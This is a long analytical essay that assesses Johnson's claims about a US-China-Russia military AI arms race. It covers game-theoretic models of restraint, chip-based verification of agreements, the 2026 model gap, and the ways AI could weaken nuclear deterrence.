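Johnson argued that "the key risk for international security" was that geopolitical pressure would compel states to use autonomous weapons before the technology was mature enough. In his notes he cited two cases in which automated systems failed in combat: an American warship's targeting system misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter in 1988, and a Patriot missile shot down a British jet in 2003. He did not show that rivalry had hurried either system into service.

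A stronger case has appeared since. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2026) concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and had kept refining its use despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found enough computing power on board to recognise and choose targets, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. However, Russia fielded the V2U during a war, where losses and jammed radio links create a different kind of pressure from the peacetime rivalry Johnson had in mind.

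Russia has also been selective. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the Russian military prioritizes computer vision, which it rates at six to nine on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. It rates its language processing, which is still experimental, at one to three. The American Foreign Policy Council reported that the Russian government turned increasingly to machines with a human in the loop when autonomy for ground robots proved hard to achieve.

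Elsa Kania, writing for Brookings (2020), thought China's military could rush untested weapons into service, though she was encouraged that its scientists had begun to debate safety. Bresnick's sources complained that China lacked standards for testing military AI and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. These problems could lead China's military to field an unreliable system even if it didn't rush.

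### Russia's 30% target

As evidence of how seriously governments took AI, Johnson wrote, without giving a source, that Russia wanted "thirty percent of its entire military force structure to be robotic by 2025". *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a report reposted on a blog that January, gives a different version, in which remotely controlled and robotic platforms would make up about 30% of Russian "combat power" in ten years. A military-industrial committee had approved the goal.

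Johnson's wording made the target sound broader, and closer to military AI, than it was. Force structure means an army's units, people and equipment, whereas combat power is a looser idea with no standard measure. A remotely controlled vehicle also doesn't need AI.

Russia had a serious programme. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, told CNAS (2020) about a classified 2014 defence ministry plan to develop military robotics through 2025. Progress was slow at first. A Russian military expert quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016) doubted that there had yet been a serious "leap forward". Russia's first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, which placed Russia behind the United States, Israel and China.

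The war in Ukraine then produced drones in huge numbers. A Ukrainian intelligence official said that Russia planned to build 79,000 Shahed attack drones in 2025 and wanted unmanned systems to eventually make up 40% of the systems on the battlefield (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output*, 2025). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* describes new unmanned units in every branch of the Russian forces.

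Nobody can say whether this amounts to 30% of combat power. It is not a force that is 30% AI, since human operators still control most drones in the war, as Wang and colleagues point out. According to the 2016 report, Russian robotics grew rapidly after the Russians recognised that they were far behind the West and China. This supports Johnson's argument because it looks like a reaction to rivals, though the technology was mostly remote-controlled.

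### What "intractable" could mean

Even if all six premises were true, it would be unclear in what sense the race was intractable. Johnson could have meant that spending leads to more spending, that states do not benefit from restraint, or that they cannot verify compliance with limits.

Spending feeds itself in Richardson's equations when two countries react to each other more strongly than cost restrains them. Secrecy and suspicion would both strengthen the reactions. But in 2019 Johnson had little evidence of such a spiral. He did not estimate how strongly either country responded to the other, and one of his footnotes contains evidence against one. It reports that the Pentagon's spending on AI contracts was "relatively flat" from 2012 to 2017, while Chinese interest in military AI was rising. His best example of growth was a reported proposal to more than triple funding for one American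 programme, which used AI to hunt for missiles.

Whether a state benefits from restraint depends on how each state ranks the possible outcomes. Game theorists use two simple models in which two states each choose to arm or hold back without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the state concerned.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
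|---|---|---|
| It arms and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival arms | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by arming, whatever its rival does. Arming gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Both states therefore arm and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Reassurance doesn't help, because even a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back does better by arming.

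The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. The only change in the table is that mutual restraint is now worth more than a lead. A state's best choice then depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. These are equal when p is two-thirds, so a state should arm if it thinks p is lower and hold back if it thinks p is higher. At 50%, arming brings 2.5 on average and restraint brings 2. At 80%, arming brings 2.8 and restraint brings 3.2.

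Johnson's premises support both games to some extent. He wrote that swarms could give states that deploy them a "decisive edge" over those without them. If a lead is worth that much, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But he also thought that AI weapons might be immature and easy to subvert, and that they could make a crisis more dangerous, including for nuclear forces. These dangers reduce the value of both a lead and mutual arming. If mutual arming in the stag hunt were worth 1 instead of 2, restraint would make sense once the rival was at least 50% likely to hold back. The risk of fielding AI weapons prematurely therefore gives both states a reason to stop.

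Secrecy, suspicion and the belief that a rival has fewer scruples mainly affect p. In a stag hunt, they can be enough to make both states arm even though both would prefer mutual restraint. The harm to a state that holds back alone also matters. If lone restraint were worth −2 instead of 0, p would have to reach 80% before holding back became the better choice.

The stag hunt fits Johnson's conclusions better. He called for political leaders to coordinate as the technology matured, and his warning applied to a world without adequate policies and norms. Such coordination makes most sense if both sides would accept mutual restraint once they trusted each other. In that case the race would be hard to stop but not strictly intractable.

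The main objection is that the two countries may not have the same incentives. Many Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to leap ahead of the United States, and a Chinese lieutenant general whom Bresnick quotes called it a "rare opportunity". A state that believes it is behind may think mutual restraint would keep it there. It might then prefer to arm regardless of what its rival did, and a rival that knew this would have to arm too.

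Even a prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if the states face the same choice year after year. Each can hold back as long as the other does, and resume its build-up if the other cheats. This works only if each can detect cheating.

### Verifying limits on military software

Cold War treaties dealt mostly with things that inspectors could count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two missiles carried different warhead configurations, so both sides could still find a physical way to tell them apart.

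Software gives inspectors much less to measure. Two drones might differ only in whether the program waits for a human to approve an attack, and their owner could change that setting after an inspection. Letting inspectors read the code would expose military secrets, and it might not show how the drone would behave, because experts cannot yet reliably predict what a neural network will do by examining its internal workings. A Chinese military scholar told Allen in 2018 that he favoured something like arms control for AI, but that AI was cheap, spread easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

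Most recent proposals therefore focus on hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes RAND researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if states monitored chips, much as nuclear inspectors track fissile material. Large data centres are hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, intelligence agencies probably already know where these centres are.

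The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A state would declare what its large clusters of chips were doing, and others would check that the declarations were true and that no clusters were missing from them. The plan has six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
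- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, whether a data centre's power use matches its declared work;
- protection and rewards for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary national intelligence.

States could start on the last three fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect such a government could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors inside data centres can often substitute for tools that do not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such inspections as feasible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

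These proposals address only part of Johnson's worry. Baker and colleagues cover activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, such as training a leading model or running it for very large numbers of users. That could include big models for military planning or intelligence, but not the targeting software on a small drone, which runs on a single onboard computer. Most of the weapons in Johnson's 2019 article, including swarms and loitering munitions, are closer to the drone than to these big models.

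Inspectors may sometimes be able to tell whether a weapon is autonomous by examining it, as Ukrainian specialists did when they inferred the V2U's autonomy from its missing radio parts. A treaty could require every armed drone to carry a working link to an operator, and inspectors could check for one. But a drone with a radio may still be able to attack without using it.

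## Whether AI changes who is militarily superior

Whether two rivals in military AI face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on how much a lead is worth. Johnson examines this in *The End of Military-Techno Pax Americana?* (2019) and the 2022 chapter. In both, he uses the concept of polarity, the number of great powers that dominate the international system, to ask whether AI will leave the world with two such powers or several.

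Johnson began with a fear he saw in Washington that Chinese progress put America's first-mover advantage in AI at risk. Many Americans believed their country had such an advantage, meaning a lead that lasts because its holder adopted the technology before others. Johnson called it "unassailable" in the same sentence that described the threat to it, but an unassailable advantage can hardly be under threat. He more cautiously predicted that competition would narrow the technological gap between the United States and China and, to a lesser extent, the gap between those two and smaller, technically advanced countries.

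### Two great powers or several

In 2022 Johnson wrote that commercial demand spreads AI widely. He expected it to turn countries such as South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand into pioneers, although he noted that South Korea still lagged for lack of investment. For specialised military systems, however, he repeated the obstacles he had listed in 2019: processors, complex algorithms and a lack of know-how. Few countries can overcome all three, so he thought the United States, China and, to a lesser degree, Russia might keep their lead in military AI.

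Johnson also made two forecasts that look incompatible. He wrote that a world dominated by the United States and China was more likely than a multipolar one in the short to medium term, but three pages later he saw "a much more multipolar reality". His conclusion roughly reconciles them by applying the first to military systems in the next few years and the second to dual-use technology in the longer run. But a thesis that allows for two powers now and several later is hard to refute. The testable part is his claim that civilian AI spreads widely while the best military AI does not.

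Johnson's emphasis on commerce led him to reject a popular comparison between AI competition and the space race. John Allen, a retired American general, and Amir Husain, a technology executive, had used the comparison to urge the United States to move faster. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had already made the case against it more fully in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He explained that two governments ran the race to the moon for national purposes, whereas companies in many countries develop AI for profit. He preferred a comparison with the late nineteenth century, when Britain, Germany, France, Japan, the United States and others competed in steel, chemicals and electricity. That competition had no finishing line, and it is unclear how much a country gained by being first if a rival followed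 closely.

Polarity also depends on much more than AI. In 2023 Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued that the United States remained safely ahead of China and that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. A reply, *The End of the American Era*, disputes how Brooks and Wohlforth read their own indicators. If scholars cannot agree on how many great powers there are now, they will struggle to show that AI has changed the number. It is easier to ask which armed forces AI strengthens relative to others.

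### From invention to military power

An invention adds little to a country's military power until its armed forces have acquired it in quantity, worked out how to fight with it (their doctrine) and reorganised their people around it. A country can lead at one of these steps and fail at the next.

The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the world's best at fighting with battleships, so it saw carriers mainly as a way to launch planes to spot targets for battleship guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare.

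Adoption can stall even when a technology works. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Before radio, captains made their own decisions at sea, and senior officers saw the technology as a threat to that authority.

Germany's decisive advantage in France in 1940 was its doctrine. Both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but only the Germans had worked out how to combine them in the fast attacks later known as blitzkrieg. Organisational problems can also hold a military back for decades. The Soviet Union failed to master carrier warfare because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with other ships is extremely difficult.

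Horowitz saw signs of similar trouble with AI. The US Navy had tested the X-47B, a drone that could autonomously take off from and land on an aircraft carrier. The Navy then decided against buying an armed drone based on the X-47B and chose a tanker drone that refuels crewed aircraft. Horowitz thought people might one day remember this decision as an early warning of American decline.

### Three predictions about who gains

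In Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organisations that adopt it. Civilian demand speeds up the spread, so he described two possible futures for AI. If armed forces mostly use adapted commercial AI, it will spread quickly and first-mover advantages will be small. If the most valuable uses have no civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, the leaders could keep their advantage for longer, and the competition would mostly involve the United States, China and Russia.

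Horowitz expected countries to feel pressure to hurry whether the technology spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, each country fears that a rival will gain a lead it cannot quickly close, and if it spreads quickly, each has to move fast just to keep up. This helps Johnson's case for an arms race, because the race does not depend on large first-mover advantages.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, specialists in military technology, are more sceptical about copying. In *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), they argued that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to imitate than a century ago, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, held in the experience of thousands of engineers rather than in blueprints. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had worked on jet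 engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

Their theory suggests that a fighter aircraft that depends on AI will be hard to copy, because a tiny fault in software or materials can destroy it. The theory works less well for simple weapons such as disposable drones, which do not need to be as reliable as a jet engine. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli said that the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away" and that reliable drones were harder to build than most people acknowledged. But *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine was making 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day by June 2026. An AI model is also easier to copy than an engine, because anyone who obtains the file has an exact copy, though engineers still need tacit knowledge to build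 the model into a weapon.

Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity, which they call a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has many uses and needs changes in other technologies before it brings large benefits. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came after they redesigned their factories so that each machine had its own motor. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

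Ding and Dafoe argue that such a technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. They rely mainly on a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Britain had a strong electrical industry and became a leader in military radio and signals intelligence. Russia's army sponsored research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical equipment, but it had few skilled people to draw on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders. General backwardness might explain this failure, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills, and found that Russia came much closer to matching Britain.

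For AI, they predicted that the largest effects would come from many improvements in areas such as logistics, communications and intelligence, possibly not until around the 2050s. They expected a wide pool of competent AI engineers to matter more than a few star researchers, so they disputed Horowitz's scenario in which commercial AI narrows the gap between militaries. They acknowledged that one historical case cannot prove much and that countries may now adopt new technology faster. The 2050s already looks late for some uses. Ukraine relies heavily on AI to find targets, according to Ferguson. An army can also load new software onto computers it already has, whereas electrification required new wiring, motors and buildings.

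### The United States and China in late 2026

Around 2019 some commentators expected China to overtake the United States in AI soon, or thought that it already had. The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* put China ahead "in many cases", in fields from facial recognition to drones. In Axios' *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* (2018), one expert warned that China could develop a lasting first-mover advantage. Johnson wrote more cautiously that China was approaching parity in several fields and might surpass the United States.

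At the end of 2026, the most capable models are still American. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), Chinese models match them on well-defined coding tasks at far lower cost, but not on the hardest reasoning. The gap has narrowed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3% in October, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper.

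Percentages like these can exaggerate how far a follower has caught up. Suppose the best American model answers 60 out of 100 test questions correctly and the best Chinese model answers 51, which is 15% fewer. Later they score 95 and 92, and the gap is only about 3%. But the Chinese model used to make 22.5% more mistakes than the American one (49 versus 40) and now makes 60% more (8 versus 5), so a commander who cares about errors would see a larger difference than before.

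Estimates in months avoid this problem but disagree with each other. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In November the same website published Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), which puts the lag at up to nine months. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, so they cannot show whether the gap has grown.

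Chips are still China's main weakness, as Johnson's point about hardware suggests. Bloomberg Intelligence found that American laboratories used plentiful Nvidia chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies used computing sparingly and might lose some performance as a result. American export controls account for part of the difference, though *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Washington stopped presuming it would refuse sales of H200-class chips to China and began reviewing them case by case. American private investment in AI is also far larger, at $285.9 billion against China's $12.4 billion in one recent annual comparison, though the Chinese figure leaves out large state funds.

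China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in December 2024 and had extended their lead by January 2026. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of published research on language models, found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use. China also has more strong developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of Chinese ones.

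It is harder to say whether the United States or China is ahead when they want different things. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because the industry is constrained and partly because of Beijing's policy priorities. American policy favours exporting complete AI systems to allies while restricting supplies to rivals, whereas China promotes open-source development abroad. These differences do not show that China is content to be second at the frontier, since a country short of chips has good reason to emphasise efficiency whatever its ambitions.

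Johnson was therefore right that the gap would narrow. Those who expected China to overtake the United States soon were right about open models but not about the most capable ones. Johnson's prediction that middle-sized countries would become pioneers has been less accurate so far. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains that states without leading models depend on the states that produce them. Open models give them an alternative, but that too could become less reliable if Washington decided which foreign models its allies may use. For now there are two main producers and many users, which is closer to Johnson's short-term forecast than to his long-term one.

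### What a few months' lead is worth in battle

The military value of a lead in AI models depends on how quickly each side's forces start using new models. Let L be the lead in months, and let D and d be the delays before the leader's and the follower's forces can use a new model. The leader's advantage in the field is L − (D − d) months. The delays below are invented, and L is six months throughout.

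| Use | Leader's delay (months) | Follower's delay (months) | Leader's advantage in the field (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws for a cyber operation | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| A planning system that needs security approval | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| A new type of drone | 48 | 36 | −6 |

Scharre's estimate that the US military is years behind American companies suggests that D can be much larger than L. But a long delay is a disadvantage only if the rival's delay is shorter, and outsiders know little about how well Chinese systems perform once military units have them.

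A lead in AI probably matters most in cyber operations, where staff can use a new model almost as soon as it is ready. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, the most capable models for this work are in American hands, and access to them is restricted. The lead matters much less for small drones, which have to run compact models on their own computers and whose production also requires motors, explosives and factories.

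Ferguson lists four things that will decide military power in the age of AI and drones: drone manufacturing, AI and its infrastructure, training data, and the ability of governments and armed forces to use them. By his account, China dominates manufacturing but lacks combat data because it has fought no war since 1979. Ukraine's manufacturers work directly with front-line units and revise their products within weeks. Ferguson argues that, all else being equal, AI "strongly favors major powers over smaller rivals", yet his best example is Ukraine's success against a much larger Russia. He attributes this success to Russian incompetence and Ukrainian ingenuity, which is close to Horowitz's view that organisation matters more than technology.

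### Could a short lead become decisive?

Some writers think history is a poor guide because AI will soon be able to do most of what people can, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade and argues that conventional strategy could not contain it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

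The case for a decisive lead is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. If each side's capability doubles every 12 months and one side is six months ahead, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. But if better AI makes each doubling take half as long as the one before (12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5), the leader is twice as capable after 18 months and nearly five times as capable after 22.5, though the follower is still only six months behind. This possibility has some support within the industry. By Ferguson's account, Anthropic, a leading American AI company, expressed concern in June 2026 that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement.

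The calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but companies can copy published methods and train their models on a rival's outputs. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow the doublings. The gap was narrowing in 2026, so there is no sign yet of a runaway lead, although public scores do not cover models that companies keep private. Horowitz doubted in 2018 that any country would get far enough ahead to secure its position before others caught up.

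Even a very large lead in AI might not give a country control over a rival with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon makes this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm such a rival, the leader would have to destroy or block nearly all its weapons on the first attempt, without having tested the plan in real conditions. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon therefore thinks even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Under his argument, a lead could still matter in smaller wars and against countries without nuclear weapons.

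In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government convinced that its rival was months from a decisive lead might pre-emptively attack the rival's laboratories or data centres, even if Fearon is right that the lead would not be decisive.

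## How AI is supposed to weaken deterrence

If Fearon is right, a country with a large lead in AI would still need to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at the first attempt. Johnson worries that AI could weaken deterrence even if no country can do this. A state that suspects its rival is close to being able to might plan to fire first, give machines more authority or build more missiles. In his 2020 Washington Quarterly article and later work, Johnson described several ways AI could create that suspicion or leave too little time to check it.

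### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Accurate missiles made fixed silos vulnerable long ago, so the nuclear powers put weapons on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. Russia and China rely heavily on these mobile launchers. AI could expose the launchers by combining data from many sensors, recognising each one and tracking it until a weapon arrives. A country that relies on them would then be less sure that it could retaliate, and an attacker would have less reason to fear retaliation.

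The idea is older than modern AI. In the late 1980s, an American research project tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to hunt Soviet mobile launchers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), which is based on three RAND workshops with nuclear specialists and AI researchers, describes the project.

To see how good such a system would have to be, suppose a country has 100 launchers and each attack on a launcher succeeds or fails independently of the others.

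| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column shows the chance of destroying all 100 launchers, which is the chance of destroying one raised to the 100th power. A system that works nine times out of ten is useless for a disarming strike. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, at least one survives in 63% of attacks. One surviving missile could destroy a city, so a sensible attacker would still hold back.

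The owner of the launchers does not know which row of the table applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival's system would destroy each launcher with a probability of 90%, and a 10% chance that the figure is 99.9%. It should then put the chance of losing every launcher in an attack at about 9%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 99.9% case, which the owner considers unlikely.

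Geist and Lohn made this point without the arithmetic. They wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. They saw signs that Russia feared such tracking. In 2015 it revealed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could carry a huge warhead past American defences. It was also investing again in large silo-based missiles, which it would have to launch during an attack because the silos would probably not survive one. But American missile defences and precision weapons also worried Russia, so these programmes are only partly evidence about AI.

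The assumption that attacks are independent is doubtful, because a decoy that works against the software once may work repeatedly. At the extreme, a system might have a 90% chance of finding every launcher and a 10% chance of finding none. It would still leave ten survivors on average, but its chance of destroying all 100 would be 90% instead of almost zero. Firing more weapons also helps less when failures are linked. Two independent shots, each with a 90% chance of hitting a launcher, give a 99% chance of at least one hit, and three give 99.9%, but no number of shots will reliably hit a launcher that nobody has found.

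Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In RAND's model, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering one launcher took three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones, so 100 launchers would take 300 or 500. One or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher were enough if fired from nearby, and even conventional weapons might work if the flight time was only a few minutes. But the attacker would have to move forces close to the launchers, which would cause great alarm. Geist and Lohn suggested that rivals could agree to keep these weapons at a distance and verify that they did.

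The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could ever do this. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a leading expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought states would always be able to trick the software. The argument about submarines is much less developed. Geist and Lohn mention better submarine hunting as a possibility but give no estimates.

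### Less time to decide

Johnson expected AI to speed up missile defence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons until people could no longer follow events. This is the race in speed that Scharre fears, applied to nuclear forces. Leaders with only minutes to check a warning may have to either fire on poor information or risk losing the ability to fire.

According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Johnson argues in his book *AI and the Bomb* that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could also undermine the careful signalling between rivals on which stability depends. For example, a state might hold its bombers back to show restraint, but this achieves nothing if the other side's software classifies the pause as preparation for an attack, or if the other side has already acted.

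But AI could also make warnings more reliable. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. Geist and Lohn thought AI could make such errors less likely, which would make it less dangerous for states to keep their forces ready to respond quickly.

Whether AI weakens deterrence depends on which errors a government most wants to avoid. A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. According to Johnson, China prioritized avoiding missed attacks because it feared an American first strike. With the same sensors and software, an operator can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train it on simulations and exercises.

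Better intelligence could calm rivals in peacetime as well, since neither could prepare an attack in secret. Geist and Lohn thought this would work only if both sides had similar access to such intelligence and neither had aggressive intentions. Johnson considered that unlikely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI is somewhat likely to raise the risk of war between great powers, but notes that leaders defused crises under great pressure during the Cold War and that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

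The danger may also be temporary. Participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its limits. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly suggests that the effect on stability may change as people gain experience with AI. But if new systems keep arriving every few months, armed forces might never get past the risky stage.

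### Drone swarms

Johnson (2020) argued in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare* that swarms could force nuclear-armed states to choose between using their weapons and losing them. A swarm could do this by exhausting the defences. If a site has 40 interceptors and each can stop one drone, at least 20 of 60 drones will get through. Those drones could destroy the radars and command posts that nuclear forces depend on, or open the way for other weapons. Drones that loiter near mobile launchers would also have the very short flight times that made conventional attacks look feasible in RAND's model.

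Johnson (2021, *In the AI age, the world must work together*) accepted that swarms might be incapable of a disarming strike, but thought the belief that they could would still be destabilising. As with missile hunting, a state may react to a capability its rival doesn't have.

Swarms might also make it harder to tell who attacked. A threat to retaliate deters only attackers who expect to be identified, and a cheap drone of a common type, with no crew to capture, may leave little evidence. This worry is more convincing for small attacks, because a swarm big enough to threaten a country's nuclear forces would need extensive preparation and launch sites within range, so there would be few suspects.

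Johnson's real-world example is China's seizure in 2016 of an American underwater drone, which China called a hazard to shipping. The United States said the seizure was unlawful, and China returned the drone after several days of argument. Johnson argues that the incident shows the risk of escalation when states have no agreed rules for new technology. It could equally show how uncrewed vehicles reduce that risk, since nobody died and no crew was captured.

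### Cyber attacks on command systems

AI could make it cheaper and easier to break into well-defended networks and search them for weaknesses. A government that finds an intruder in the network that controls its nuclear forces can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to block launch orders or feed false data to the warning system. If it fears the worst, it may let officers launch without further orders, or act before the network fails. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts regard even espionage in these networks as highly escalatory.

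Johnson's evidence that such attacks are possible is indirect. In 2011 a virus infected the systems that crews at an American air base in Nevada used to fly drones over the Middle East, and analysts found it extremely hard to detect. But the virus was ordinary malware, and it infected drone cockpits rather than nuclear command systems. Johnson also expected AI to help defenders, and deterrence may depend less on the balance between attack and defence than on whether a government trusts its own network in a crisis.

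An enemy might be able to fool military software without breaking into it. Geist and Lohn describe how small changes to an image, invisible to people, can make software misclassify it. Similarly, an enemy could in principle move its forces in a pattern that warning software had learned to treat as harmless. An attacker that believed it had found such a pattern might strike first because it expected no response. But a state confident it could fool its rival's missile-hunting software would have less reason to fear a first strike.

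### Delegating decisions to machines

A state that doubts that its weapons or leaders would survive an attack can automate its retaliation. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but also means nobody can stop the response to a false alarm. Johnson expected the temptation to do this to be greatest for states less confident in their ability to retaliate, and named China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia.

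The historical record is mildly reassuring. According to Geist and Lohn, American and Soviet officials did not want computers to make launch decisions, partly because they wanted to keep that power themselves. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic system called the Dead Hand. It chose a version called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to officers in the field if the political leadership was cut off, but still required a person to act. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear use. The United States and China affirmed this together in 2024.

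Such promises do not cover advice from machines. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Johnson's best historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of an American first strike. Its operators often fed it data biased by fear, and its output then strengthened that fear. At the RAND workshops, some participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a nuclear decision, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Their views seemed to differ by age, which suggests that resistance may fade.

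Johnson's example of why judgement matters shows that people can be inflexible too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a missile test in California nearly led to catastrophe because officers followed their instructions without asking whether they still made sense. A better reason to worry about machines is that every copy of a program may make the same mistake at once and keep making it, whereas people usually make mistakes one at a time.

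Johnson also conceded that uncertainty about AI might make an opponent more cautious. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But automation can deter only an opponent who knows about it, and Johnson thought a state would struggle to demonstrate it before a crisis.

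### The stability–instability paradox

Most of these mechanisms would operate during a crisis or a small war, so it matters how often nuclear powers get into one. In 1961 the strategist Glenn Snyder argued that nuclear weapons can make small wars more likely. He reasoned that if each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, neither will start an all-out war, so both may feel safe enough to fight over smaller things. This is called the stability–instability paradox.

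In his 2024 article, Johnson compares two interpretations of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, which he considers dominant, fear of nuclear war limits escalation, so there is little risk that a small conflict will become nuclear. In the "brinkmanship" model, there is no reliable limit. Leaders know that events could get out of hand and use that danger to pressure each other, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. Johnson sides with the second model and argues that AI increases the role of chance because it shortens deliberation, adds to the confusion of battle and introduces new kinds of accident.

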